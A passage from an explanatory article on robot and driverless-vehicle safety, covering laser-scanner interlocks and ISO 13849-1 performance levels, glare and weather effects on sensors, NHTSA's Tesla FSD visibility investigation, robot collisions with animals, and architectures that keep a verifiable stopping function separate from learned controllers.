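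Trucks therefore switch between fields as they speed up and slow down. The most capable version of the S3000 stores up to 32 sets of fields. A set can also include a larger warning field, where an object makes the truck slow down early. This reduces brake wear and may avoid a full stop, but SICK forbids using the warning field to protect people.

The speed measurement is now part of the interlock, because if it reads too low, the truck will select a field that is too short. SICK requires the parts that switch the field to meet the same safety level as the scanner, so the wheels need two independently wired speed sensors. The scanner compares their readings and uses the higher one.

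Engineers allow the two readings to differ by a set tolerance of up to 45%, because wheels turn at different rates in a bend and tyres wear unevenly. If the difference exceeds that tolerance for more than 20 seconds at speeds above 0.3 m/s, the scanner locks itself in the stopped state. It does the same if the sensors report opposite directions for more than 0.4 seconds at speeds of 0.1 m/s or more.

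### Performance levels

Every part of this chain can fail. ISO 13849-1 grades safety functions by how rarely they fail dangerously, which for a scanner means failing to trigger a stop when something is in the field. There are five performance levels, and Schneider Electric's *Performance Level (PL)* gives their limits:

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between failures (hours) |
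|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 to 330,000 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 330,000 to 1 million |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 million to 10 million |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 million to 100 million |

SICK rates the S3000 at level d and gives its failure rate as 8 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. A scanner that ran continuously for its intended life of 20 years would have about a 1.4% chance of a dangerous failure, so about 14 such failures would be expected in a fleet of 1,000. Such a failure injures someone only if a person is in the truck's path before anyone notices the fault.

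SICK approves the S3000 scanner for functions up to level d, although its failure rate would fit level e. *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019) lists the other factors that determine the level: the arrangement of channels, the share of faults that tests detect, the quality of the software and the measures against design errors. The S3000 has the two-channel structure that the standard calls category 3.

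A level applies to the whole safety function, from sensor to brake, and designers usually add up the failure rates of its parts. If the controller contributed 1 × 10⁻⁸ and the drive and brakes 5 × 10⁻⁸, the total with the S3000 would be 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is within level d.

ANSI, the American standards body, lists the fourth edition of ISO 13849-1, from 2023, as the most recent. Standards for particular machines specify which level each function needs. The standard for driverless trucks is ISO 3691-4, whose second edition, ISO's *Industrial trucks* (2023), replaced the 2020 edition. It has separate clauses on detecting people in the truck's path and on avoiding automatic restarts. ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robot arms.

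Some of the figures used to determine a level are supported by weaker evidence than their precision suggests. When a manufacturer supplies no reliability data for certain control circuits, designers may assume an average of ten years to a dangerous failure per channel, although they can then claim level c at most. The 2023 edition also lets designers use a points system instead of a test to show resistance to electromagnetic interference. DGUV says that measures such as shielding earn between 10 and 30 points each, and that a two-channel system needs 280. IEEE's *Does ISO 13849-1:2023 work for you* (2023), a critical talk, lists this method among the edition's technical flaws because it came from DGUV without peer-reviewed publications or trial data.

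### What a performance level leaves out

A performance level measures how reliably a device does its specified job, but not whether that job covers every danger. IDEC, a maker of industrial controls, quotes the standard's definition, which limits the level to performance "under foreseeable conditions". The standard also doesn't specify which safety functions a particular machine needs, according to ANSI's summary of its scope.

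In a risk assessment, designers list the hazards and define a safety function for each one that the controls must address. According to DGUV, the definition must include the event that triggers the function, the required reaction, the maximum response time and the conditions for restarting. Suppose designers list "person standing in the aisle" but overlook "person kneeling on a raised platform". They may install a scanner at performance level d and meet every numerical target, and the truck can still hit the kneeling person. This accident wouldn't count as a dangerous failure of the scanner, because the scanner would have worked as specified.

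ISO 3691-4 makes the task easier for trucks by listing hazards. TÜV Rheinland (2021), a testing company, explained that the previous edition based its required performance levels on its hazard list. The 2023 edition also lists significant hazards that it doesn't cover. Both lists help designers avoid oversights, but neither can include a hazard that nobody has thought of.

Safe failures don't count towards the level either. If a faulty scanner stopped the truck ten times a day for no reason, its rate of dangerous failures would be unchanged. The operator would still have a serious problem, and staff might be tempted to bypass the scanner, which would make the truck less safe. Partly to address this risk, the 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 requires designers to reduce any motivation to defeat a safety function.

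### What the scanner cannot tell apart or detect

The scanner measures only distance, so a person, a cardboard box and a large leaf in the protective field all have the same effect. A truck will therefore stop for a person in an unusual costume, whom a camera model might not recognise, but every passing truck will also stop for a strip of loose packaging film hanging into an aisle. The scanner cannot distinguish the film from a person. Engineers can require more scans before a stop or make the field narrower, but extra scans also slow the response to people, and a narrower field leaves less room for error.

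As on the MiR1200, the scanner can miss transparent objects and anything above or below its plane. A tabletop or an overhanging load can be above the plane while its supports stand outside the truck's path, and a small animal may pass below it. The scanner also can't detect anything behind a pillar, and SICK doesn't permit the S3000 to be used outdoors.

Changing the height of the scanner only changes what it misses. On a fixed machine with the scanner set to detect 70 mm objects, beams close to the floor may pass on either side of an ankle. At calf height the leg is thick enough to detect, but if the beams are more than 300 mm above the floor, someone could crawl underneath. On a vehicle, SICK limits the height to 200 mm so that the scanner can detect a person lying on the floor.

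## Why does intense light stop some robots while others drive on?

Low sun can blind both safety laser scanners and cameras. When a scanner such as SICK's outdoor model is dazzled, it switches its safety outputs off, so the machine stops even if nobody is near it. A dazzled camera still delivers an image, so a car that steers by camera, such as a Tesla using Full Self-Driving (FSD), drives on unless its software detects that the image is poor. FSD is a driver-assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises.

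### A dazzled scanner

SICK makes a separate scanner for outdoor use. It times infrared pulses, as the S3000 does, and its protective field reaches up to 4 m, according to the manual for one version, SICK's *outdoorScan3* (2019). Sunlight also contains infrared light. When the sun or a lamp lies in the plane that the laser sweeps, its light enters the receiver along with the reflected pulses and can mask them.

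Like the S3000, the scanner checks for dazzle so that lost echoes aren't mistaken for empty space. It first flashes a dazzle warning on its display, and staff should look for a light source such as the sun, a halogen lamp or a stroboscope and cover or remove it. If the scanner reaches what SICK calls a dazzle error, it switches off all its safety outputs. A later manual for another version, SICK's *outdoorScan3 Core I/O* (2022), limits this to "the associated safety outputs".

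SICK describes dazzle as a loss of availability, because the machine switches off when nobody is in the protective field. It describes ice, condensation, spray, insects and falling leaves in almost the same words. To prevent these nuisance stops, SICK advises engineers to keep lamps out of the scan plane, fit a weather hood or recess the scanner into the vehicle's body, and align the plane horizontally or slightly downwards. With that alignment, the sun can shine along the plane only when it is close to the horizon.

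Dirt on the front cover also triggers a warning, then a stop if nobody cleans it. The dirt sensors are at the base of the cover, where water and dirt collect, so they can stop the machine even when the rest of the cover is clean. SICK suggests mounting the scanner upside down so that dirt falls past the sensors.

### Rain, snow and fog

SICK specifies the outdoor scanner for rain of up to 10 mm per hour, which it calls strong, and for moderate snowfall equivalent to 3 mm of water per hour. In fog, visibility must be at least 50 m. SICK says a machine can generally achieve 99% availability within these limits, which leaves it unavailable for about five minutes of an eight-hour shift. The 99% figure comes from a simulation based on real measurements, and it doesn't cover sunlight.

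It also assumes the largest protective field, an object size of 70 mm, and four scans before a stop. The extra scans help because a raindrop has usually moved by the next one. If drops cause a false detection at one spot in 1% of scans, independently each time, the probability of two in a row is 1 in 10,000, and the probability of four in a row is 1 in 100 million.

Fog stays in the scanner's view from one scan to the next. In thick fog, the scanner detects the fog itself and switches off often and for long periods, so SICK recommends a field of 2 m or less. A truck with a shorter field must drive more slowly. With the reaction time, deceleration and margin from the earlier table of field lengths, it can drive at about 2.5 m/s with a 4 m field and about 1.7 m/s with a 2 m field.

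Bad weather doesn't always end in a safe stop, however, because the scanner stops for a loss of information only if its designers built a test for it and that test is switched on. SICK doesn't guarantee detection outside the specified conditions, and it warns that oil or grease on the cover may impair detection. Like the S3000, the scanner stops the machine when too few reflections return, which would happen constantly in an open yard. Engineers can turn this check off for large areas, but the scanner may then miss an object placed directly in front of its cover, so SICK requires regular inspections.

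### What bright light does to an image

A camera pixel collects light during a short exposure and converts the amount into a number, up to a maximum that is 255 in many image formats. Suppose a white van should give a value of 400 and the bright sky behind it 900. Both come out as 255, which is called saturation, and the van's outline disappears. Later processing can't recover the outline from that image because the van and the sky have identical values.

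A shorter exposure can prevent saturation. At a quarter of the exposure, the van gives 100 and the sky 225, so the van's outline is visible again. But a pedestrian in dark clothes drops from 8 to 2 while the background drops from 12 to 3, and noise can easily hide a difference of 1. Some cameras combine long and short exposures to cover a wider range of brightness, but that range still has an upper limit.

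Glare also affects parts of the image that aren't saturated. Some sunlight scatters inside the lens or on a dirty windscreen and spreads over the picture as flare. A common measure of the contrast between an object of brightness *I*₁ and a background of brightness *I*₂ is

*C* = |*I*₁ − *I*₂| / (*I*₁ + *I*₂)

If a dark car sends 400 photons to a pixel and the road beside it sends 600, the contrast (the difference divided by the sum) is 200/1,000 = 0.2. Flare that adds 20,000 photons to both pixels reduces it to 200/41,000, or about 0.005. The difference is still 200 photons, but photon counts vary randomly by roughly their square root. In the road pixel, this noise rises from about 24 photons to about 143, so the difference falls from about eight times the noise to 1.4 times. A model can combine many pixels, so a large, nearby car may remain detectable when a small, distant one no longer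 is. Fog and airborne dust also scatter light into the camera, and they block some of the light from the object.

A camera saturated by intense light still delivers complete images on schedule, so a watchdog timer detects no fault and the perception model computes an output as usual. Additional software must judge whether the image contains enough information to drive by, which is harder than detecting a missing measurement. Counting saturated pixels isn't enough, for example, because a white patch over the car ahead is far more harmful than one in the sky.

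### The investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving

In mid-2021, Tesla began to switch from cameras and radar to cameras alone. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said in a post quoted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* that vision had become so good that radar made the overall signal noisier. Tesla also introduced a "degradation detection system", software meant to recognise when the cameras' view is too poor and alert the driver, who is the fallback.

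The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened a preliminary evaluation of this software on 17 October 2024, after four crash reports. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which, according to Jalopnik, is often the last step before a recall. The number of vehicles covered rose from about 2.4 million to 3.2 million.

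In the summary that closed its preliminary evaluation, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), NHTSA reported nine crashes, in which one person died and another was injured. In the crashes it reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Tesla's replies revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

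The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it the following June and began developing an update to the detector a day later. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. Tesla did not claim that the update would have prevented those three crashes, or that it would have affected the other six.

Nine crashes among millions of cars don't give a failure rate. NHTSA believes gaps in Tesla's data and labelling may have led to under-reporting. But the crash reports don't include cases where the detector alerted the driver in time.

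### The claim about photon counting

On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla said that a breakthrough it called direct photon counting eliminates the degradation caused by glare. If the term means that the software uses raw sensor readings, the idea has some merit, because ordinary image processing can discard small differences in brightness that the sensor recorded. But it couldn't restore detail in pixels that had reached their maximum reading, or remove the random noise that flare adds. "Eliminates" is therefore a strong claim, and NHTSA cites no test results that support it.

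NHTSA also didn't know when Tesla deployed the updated detector or which cars had it. In the document opening its engineering analysis, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the agency extends its concern to the detector "both as originally deployed and later updated". Outsiders can check little of this because, according to Land Line's *Tesla 'self-driving' feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, nearly all of the 55 documents on the investigation's web page were completely redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction.

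### The July 2026 information request

NHTSA's letter to Tesla of 2 July 2026, *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, defines reduced visibility as conditions that the vehicle cannot clear. Ordinary rain and darkness may not count, because wipers and headlights can deal with them. A footnote adds that exposure compensation may do the same for light shining into a camera.

In the letter, NHTSA names two pieces of Tesla software, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". For each, it asks how many training and test examples contain fog, glare or dust, where Tesla set the classification threshold, and how many alarms were correct and how many were false. These questions suggest that the detector is itself a learned model. If so, an unfamiliar kind of glare could make the driving model and the detector fail together, a common-cause failure.

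NHTSA asks how long the software takes to recognise an obscured view, how much later the alert comes, and whether the car brakes or steers before it hands over control. It also asks how far away the system can detect objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. Finally, it requests the monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would help to calculate a crash rate.

NHTSA also asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024. The agency says the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had exceeded what FSD could handle, or that they had to intervene. It lists public statements that could encourage this misunderstanding. Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and Musk, replying to a post about its struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight, wrote that it "can operate in all conditions".

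NHTSA also asks about changes meant to reduce false alarms and unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether they made the software miss more real cases. This trade-off is likely when engineers adjust only the threshold. Raising it makes the car brake for fewer harmless reflections, but dangerous glare also passes without an alert more often.

The most quoted item in the letter is an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA considers it relevant to the limits of a camera-only system and asks for the tests and discussions behind it. The title alone proves little. Playtech's *Tesla, pusă sub presiune de propriul document „Radar Saves Us"* cautions that the contents aren't public and that the phrase could be ironic or refer to one narrow technical scenario.

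Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. Digital Trends' October overview, *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, lists no recall or other outcome of the visibility investigation. In November, Tesla began releasing FSD version 15 to early-access users and claimed a 25-fold reduction in critical driver interventions. Nedelea points out in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* that Tesla gave no baseline for the figure.

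UA.News' *Tesla begins rolling out Full Self-Driving v15* lists better recognition of road signs, debris and deep puddles among v15's improvements, but not better performance in glare. The new version monitors the driver's attention less strictly in its higher-speed profiles. That could make a late alert more dangerous, because a distracted driver takes longer to respond.

### Why a car can't simply copy the scanner

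A warehouse truck can simply stop whenever intense light dazzles its scanner. From 1.5 m/s it comes to rest within two metres, and stopping usually causes only a delay. SICK also restricts the outdoor scanner to industrial sites closed to the public, where only adults who have received safety instructions may enter.

The same formula for stopping distance gives very different results on a motorway. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), its driver needs two seconds to take over, and it brakes at 6 m/s². The car covers 60 m before the brakes act and another 75 m while braking, for a total of 135 m. If the alert comes one second before impact, the car is 30 m from the obstacle and hits it before the driver has touched the brake.

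A car that stopped in its lane at every burst of glare would create a new hazard for the traffic behind it. TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes* describes two cars that had stopped completely on freeways before the crashes.

A car could instead slow down until it can stop within the distance at which its cameras still detect obstacles reliably. Suppose that glare reduces this distance to 60 m and that the car brakes automatically after half a second, again at 6 m/s². The highest speed *v* from which it can stop in time satisfies

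0.5*v* + *v*²/12 = 60,

which gives *v* = 24 m/s, or about 86 km/h. The car would lose some speed but keep moving with the traffic. However, the software would have to estimate the 60 m correctly from the same degraded images. If it estimated 120 m, the car would drive too fast for the conditions without any alarm.

A sensor that works on a different principle could provide an independent check. Radar measures distance with radio waves, so sunlight doesn't dazzle it, and fog and dust affect it much less than they affect light-based sensors. Its drawbacks, according to Playtech, include false reflections, misinterpreted objects and the difficulty of combining radar with other data. For bad weather, SICK advises users of its outdoor scanner to have another monitoring system take over the safety function. Where the rules permit, it also suggests a manual bypass if a trained person watches the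 machine.

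## What happens when an animal crosses a robot's path?

Whether a robot stops for an animal depends mainly on the robot's sensors. A safety laser scanner stops the robot when anything large enough crosses its scanning plane. A bumper stops it only after contact. A learned detector may miss the animal, mislabel it, or detect it correctly but misjudge its distance or next movement.

### A cat and a dog in front of a scanner

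Suppose a warehouse truck's scanner sweeps a plane 150 mm above the floor, and engineers have set it to detect objects at least 70 mm wide. A standing cat's trunk is roughly 120 to 250 mm above the floor, so it crosses the plane and the truck stops. A cat asleep on the floor may be only 120 mm high, in which case the laser passes over it.

A large dog may be no easier to detect. Its belly may be 350 mm above the floor, so only its legs cross the scanner's plane, and each is perhaps 40 mm thick. At 1.7 m, beams at half-degree spacing are about 15 mm apart, so two or three should hit each leg. The scanner may well stop the truck, but the 70 mm setting doesn't guarantee it. If the dog lies down, its trunk crosses the plane and detection is much more certain.

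Animals also move fast. With the reaction time and braking assumed earlier, a truck travelling at 1.5 m/s needs 1.5 m to stop. If a cat runs in from the side half a metre ahead, the scanner correctly triggers a stop, but the truck still reaches that spot at 1.4 m/s, so the cat is safe only if it keeps running.

### Bumpers and small animals

A bumper is a pressure-sensitive strip or a movable cover with a switch behind it. The switch triggers only above a certain force, so that tall grass or vibration doesn't set it off. Suppose this force is 10 newtons and an animal on a lawn resists being pushed with a force of about half its weight. A 30 kg dog standing still would resist with about 150 newtons and a 4 kg cat with about 20, so both would trigger the switch. A 200 g young hedgehog would resist with about 1 newton, so the robot would push it along or ride over it.

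This question matters most for robotic lawnmowers, because they carry blades close to the ground. Rasmussen and colleagues (2021), in *Wildlife Conservation at a Garden Level*, ran 18 models into dead hedgehogs. No model detected a hedgehog without touching it, and none detected young ones weighing less than 200 g. Some models caused extensive injuries. Mowers with pivoting blades, skid plates or front-wheel drive did less damage.

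In *Testing the Impact of Robotic Lawn Mowers on European Hedgehogs* (2024), Rasmussen and colleagues ran a second round of collision tests on 19 models, again with dead hedgehogs. With one exception in the whole series, the mowers had to touch the hedgehog to detect it. Some models injured hedgehogs and others did not. Larger hedgehogs were less likely to be injured, and height mattered more than any other measure of size. Neither the hedgehog's position nor the technical features the team examined affected the risk of injury. Buyers therefore can't identify a safe mower from a list of design features, and each model has to be tested.

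The team designed a standard safety test for that purpose. It had already studied how live hedgehogs behave by confronting 50 of them with a mower whose blades could not cut. *Facing Danger* (2024) reports that the animals positioned themselves in seven ways, and that the bolder ones reacted less predictably. Collisions with dead hedgehogs show only what happens to an animal that stays where it is, so they don't give the rate of injuries in real gardens.

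No maker of vacuum robots or household humanoids appears to have published comparable collision data for cats or dogs in 2025 or 2026.

### What a learned detector can get wrong

A camera-based detector can miss an animal that covers too little of the image, even though a camera has no fixed plane for the animal to pass under. With a typical focal length of 1,000 pixels, a cat 25 cm tall is about 8 pixels high at a distance of 30 m, and a dog 60 cm tall is 20 pixels high. The detector is therefore more likely to miss the cat.

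A wrong label can be harmless or fatal, depending on what the planner does with it. A self-driving car's detector with a fixed list of labels might classify a large dog as a child, and the car would brake anyway. If it classified a cat as a plastic bag, and the planner permitted driving over plastic bags, the car would drive over the cat.

In tests in Australia, Volvo's Large Animal Detection system had trouble judging how far away kangaroos were. In 2017, the system was already in use in Volvo's S90 and XC90 models to monitor the road for deer, elk and caribou, according to BBC News' *Volvo's driverless cars 'confused' by kangaroos*. David Pickett, Volvo's technical manager in Australia, said that a kangaroo looked further away in mid-air and closer when it landed. Such systems typically use the ground as a reference point, according to Gizmodo Australia.

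The geometry shows how large the error can be. A camera at height *h* views the feet of a standing animal at an angle *θ* below the horizon, and the software can compute the distance as

*d* = *h*/tan *θ*

This calculation assumes that the animal's feet are on the ground. Suppose that the camera is 1.3 m high and a kangaroo 20 m away has its feet 0.5 m in the air. The feet are 0.8 m below the camera, so tan *θ* = 0.8/20 = 0.04 and the computed distance is 1.3/0.04 = 32.5 m. When the kangaroo lands, the estimate drops to 20 m in a fraction of a second. This error can occur even if the detector labels the animal perfectly. A lidar would avoid the error because it measures distance directly.

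Pickett also said that a kangaroo's shape changes between standing and moving, which makes it harder to recognise. Volvo had no such trouble with deer or caribou, according to SiliconANGLE's *Volvo's self-driving car technology meets formidable foe in Australia's kangaroo* (2017). Pickett gave no error rates, and he said the problem would not delay driverless cars in Australia.

### The cat under the taxi

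Shortly before midnight on 27 October 2025, a driverless Waymo taxi killed a shop cat called Kit Kat in San Francisco's Mission District. Waymo told Mission Local (2025), a neighbourhood news site, that the cat "darted under our vehicle as it was pulling away".

Security footage that emerged in December contradicted this. Mission Local reported that the cat was under the taxi for about 25 seconds before the car drove off, and witnesses said the cat had first sat in front of the car for five to eight seconds. According to The New York Times' *How Kit Kat Was Killed* (2025), a passer-by, Meg Brigman, crouched by the front of the car and tried to lure the cat out. The cat retreated towards the back, and once Brigman had moved out of the taxi's path, it pulled away and a rear tyre hit the cat. Waymo said it had left her out of its first statement to avoid suggesting she was to blame.

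Waymo's cars have no sensors underneath, so even a better-trained detector could not have found the cat once it was under the car. The software could only have used what the sensors had recorded before then. Missy Cummings, who heads a robotics centre at George Mason University, told Mission Local that the cars lack "object permanence" and lose track of anything that passes beneath them. Her claim is probably too broad in general, because tracking software often keeps an object's last position for a while after it disappears. But whatever the software retained in this case did not stop the car from moving.

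SICK requires a restart interlock where a scanner can't cover the whole danger area. A parked taxi's sensors can't cover the space under it either, yet the taxi sets off by itself. An equivalent rule would keep the taxi parked if something had gone under it and not come out. But the taxi would need to reliably detect a cat going under it, and each false detection would leave it stuck at the kerb.

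Brigman's behaviour was another clue that something was wrong. Matthew Wansley, a law professor who specialises in automotive technology, told The New York Times that Waymo's cars predict people's movements well but probably couldn't infer a problem from a woman looking under the car. Brigman also had no quick way to stop the car, since the only official option for people outside is to scan a QR code that leads to contact details.

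People still disagree about whether a human driver would have avoided killing the cat. A driver can't see under the car either, but might have noticed Brigman and asked what was wrong. Cars kill hundreds of animals a year in San Francisco, a spokeswoman for the city's animal control agency said in a press report in the AI Incident Database. The city keeps no exact count, so nobody can compare Waymo's rate with human drivers'.

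### Animals that run into the road

About a month later, on a Sunday evening, another Waymo hit a small, unleashed dog in the city's Western Addition. The dog reportedly had to be put down because of its severe injuries (KTVU, *Waymo hits a dog in San Francisco*). A Waymo car had also killed a small dog in the city in May 2023 (Guzman, 2023, *A Waymo driverless car hit and killed a 'small dog'*).

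In a description filed with NHTSA (2025) of a collision that matches the one in 2025, Waymo gives the car's speed as 20 mph and places the animal in the car's lane. The description doesn't mention braking or say how far ahead the animal appeared, and whether the car could have stopped depends heavily on that distance. At 20 mph (8.9 m/s), a car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 11 m to stop. If a dog ran out 8 m ahead, a car with a perfect detector would still hit it at about 6 m/s. If the dog had been in clear view 20 m ahead, the same car could have stopped easily.

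Other reports suggest that timing is sometimes the problem. Waymo told NHTSA that in Los Angeles in May 2026, one of its cars slowed for a domestic animal that had run into the road but still hit it. It said the same happened with a raccoon in Texas that January, with a test driver aboard. In a September 2025 report, Waymo said a cat in Austin had come out from behind a parked vehicle on a narrow street. In the first two cases the car had evidently detected something, though perhaps later than it should have.

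Espeland (2026), in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*, analysed 1,437 crashes of cars and other light vehicles with automated driving systems between July 2021 and June 2025. The vehicle drove forward into a pedestrian or an animal in only 21 of them. Her table doesn't separate pedestrians from animals, and she makes no safety claims in the presentation.

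### Grey kittens at night

Tesla's robotaxis rely on cameras, which have particular difficulty on dark roads. In October 2026, Tesla moved the closing time of its Austin service from 10 to 11 p.m. Musk wrote that the main remaining problem was to avoid hitting pets that barely stand out after dark, such as "grey kittens on grey tarmac". Potter's *Elon Musk Says Gray Kittens Are Grounding Tesla Robotaxis At Night* also quotes his claim that cameras can see very well in the dark if the software counts photons.

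As with glare, counting photons doesn't remove their random variation. Suppose a kitten's fur reflects 10% more light than the road. In daylight, a pixel might receive 10,000 photons from the road and 11,000 from the kitten, so the difference is about ten times the noise. At night, it might receive 100 and 110, and the difference is no larger than the noise. A distant kitten also covers few pixels, and the car has little time to combine successive images.

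Lidar supplies its own light, so darkness affects it much less than it affects cameras. Waymo's newest system has four lidar units and six radars alongside its 13 cameras, according to Potter. But Kit Kat's death shows that better sensors don't help with an animal outside their field of view.

Musk later called Waymo's cars "pet destroyers" while promoting an update for detecting animals at night (Price, 2026, *Elon Musk calls Waymo cars 'pet destroyers'*). Tesla has also published clips of its robotaxis responding to hazards, including loose pets, but Tesla chose the clips, so they don't establish a collision rate. Tesla's robotaxis had driven 3.3 million miles autonomously, compared with more than 271 million for Waymo by June 2026, according to Infobae's *En video* (2026). If both had the same collision rate per mile, Waymo would have hit about 80 times as many animals.

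### What the rules require

Regulators have pursued Waymo over other matters. A federal investigation made public in January 2026 concerns a Waymo that struck a child near a school. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* mentions the cat and dog only as background. A recall in December 2025 dealt with stopped school buses, and California's freeway ban of November 2026 followed incidents in construction zones, according to the advocacy article *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure* (Hatlestad, 2026).

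After Kit Kat's death, San Francisco supervisor Jackie Fielder called for a law that would let counties vote on banning self-driving cars, The Washington Times (2025) reported. Waymo appears to have faced no legal penalty over the cat or the dog, according to Dagens PS's *Koppla husdjuren*. NHTSA's investigation of Tesla in poor visibility isn't specifically about cats or night driving, according to Globes' *האתגר המפתיע של המונית האוטונומית של מאסק*.

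In the US crash data, an injured pet counts as damaged property. The entry for the San Francisco dog lists the severity as property damage with no reported injury, although the dog was hurt, according to the description. Waymo reported a collision with a deer in Burlingame, California, to NHTSA because a vehicle had to be towed. Collisions with wild animals that leave the car drivable may therefore be missing from the data.

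Machine safety standards mainly protect people. The detection requirements for driverless trucks in ISO 3691-4 concern people, and SICK's rules for scanner height and safety margins are based on the human body. The 2014 edition of ISO 13482, the standard for personal care robots, deals primarily with hazards to people but includes domestic animals where appropriate. A driverless truck that fully meets ISO 3691-4 may not be required to detect a cat unless its designers list animals as a hazard in their risk assessment and define a safety function for them.

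## Why is the part that stops the robot kept separate from the part that moves it?

Engineers keep the part that stops the robot separate because they can verify it, which means showing by proof or exhaustive testing that it meets its specification. Nobody can yet verify the large learned model that moves the robot because it is too complex, but a function that only stops the robot can be small enough to verify. The robot's safety should therefore depend on the stopping function, whatever the model commands.

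Proving that conventional software meets its specification takes a lot of work. For seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 10,000 lines, the proof was 200,000 lines long and took 25 to 30 person-years. A learned perception model doesn't even have a precise specification. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) points out that developers use machine learning for perception because nobody can state briefly which output each image should produce.

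Testing is a poor substitute. Jackson and colleagues cite an estimate that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles to show, with 95% confidence, that they cause fewer deaths per mile than human drivers. Waymo's cars had driven almost that far by June 2026, but Jackson and colleagues note that any change to the code invalidates that evidence.

### A part small enough to verify

Canadian rules require nuclear power stations to separate their safety systems completely from their control systems. At the Darlington station, the safety systems had tens of thousands of lines of code and the control system had hundreds of thousands, according to *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity* (Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum, 2012). Verifying the control system takes much more than ten times as much effort, because the number of situations to check grows exponentially with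 the size of the program. A program with 20 on/off variables has about a million possible states, and one with 40 has about a trillion.

Separation keeps the part on which safety depends small, and that part interacts very little with the rest of the machine. Wassyng and colleagues argue that the two systems together are still as complex as a combined one would be. They also report growing pressure from manufacturers, not regulators, to relax the separation rule.

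### The Simplex architecture

The computer scientist Lui Sha described a general version of this idea, the Simplex architecture, in the 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the principle with sorting. Suppose programmers have proved a slow sorting program correct but can't verify a fast one. They can still use the fast one if a small, verified program prevents it from altering any items and checks that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. Checking the order of 1,000 items takes 999 comparisons, while sorting them with a slow method such as bubble sort may take 499,500.

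A robot's commands are harder to check, because there is often no way to determine whether a command is correct. Sha's solution is to ask only whether the robot could still recover after carrying it out. A Simplex system has three parts:

- A complex controller, such as a learned policy, does the robot's normal work and comes with no guarantee.
- A simple controller can bring the robot to safety from a known set of states, for example by braking.
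- A decision module applies the switching rule.

At each step, the decision module predicts the state that the complex controller's command would lead to. If the simple controller could still recover from that state, the module passes the command on. Otherwise, it gives control to the simple controller. The robot therefore never enters a state from which the simple controller can't recover, provided that it starts in a recoverable state and the predictions are right.

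The Boeing 777 has a similar arrangement. Its normal flight controller runs complex software, and a second controller uses the simpler control laws of the older 747. Sha explains that the normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the second one can handle.

Designers must also decide when to switch back. If the complex controller regains control as soon as the robot is safe, it may repeat the same command, and the two controllers can alternate rapidly. This "chatter" wears out motors and brakes. A latched design avoids it by keeping the simple controller in control until a separate condition holds, such as a person's approval. The switching rule has to suit the particular machine, so engineers must design a new one for each use, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025).

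### Acting and checking components

Engineers often call the component that acts the "doer" and the component that can veto its commands the "checker". In a warehouse truck, the planner is the doer and the safety circuit is the checker. The separation fails if the doer can overrule the checker. *Command Override Anti-Pattern for autonomous system safety* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) warns against designs in which a driving system can cancel a stop by signalling to the checker that a manoeuvre is safe, because a fault in the driving system could then cancel a stop that was needed.

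They also warn against relying on a regular "heartbeat" signal as proof that the doer is healthy, because a hardware timer may keep sending the signal after most of the driving software has crashed.

To test a design, Koopman and his co-authors imagine that the doer is malicious and knows every detail of the system. If such a doer could cause an accident, safety depends on the doer too, and engineers must build it to the same standard as the checker. On a warehouse truck, for example, a planner that could choose the protective field would fail this test because it could select a short field at high speed. The S3000 scanner prevents this when it selects the field using its own wheel-speed sensors.

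### Run-time assurance in aviation

Aircraft engineers use the term run-time assurance for a mechanism that checks an unverified controller's commands during operation and replaces or changes the unsafe ones. The unverified controller can be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student pilot who passed out in an F-16 in May 2016 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. A system called Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level and pulled the jet up, and the jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

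Auto GCAS computes the path that its own recovery manoeuvre would take and activates when that path, with a safety buffer, meets the terrain. It therefore didn't need to detect that the pilot was unconscious, and the same method would work if a neural network were flying.

According to Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), ASTM F3269, a standard for unmanned aircraft that first appeared in 2017, describes how to bound the flight behaviour of aircraft that contain "complex functions", a term that includes learned components. One aim is to let manufacturers change the complex function later without having the whole aircraft certified again.

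### Safety filters

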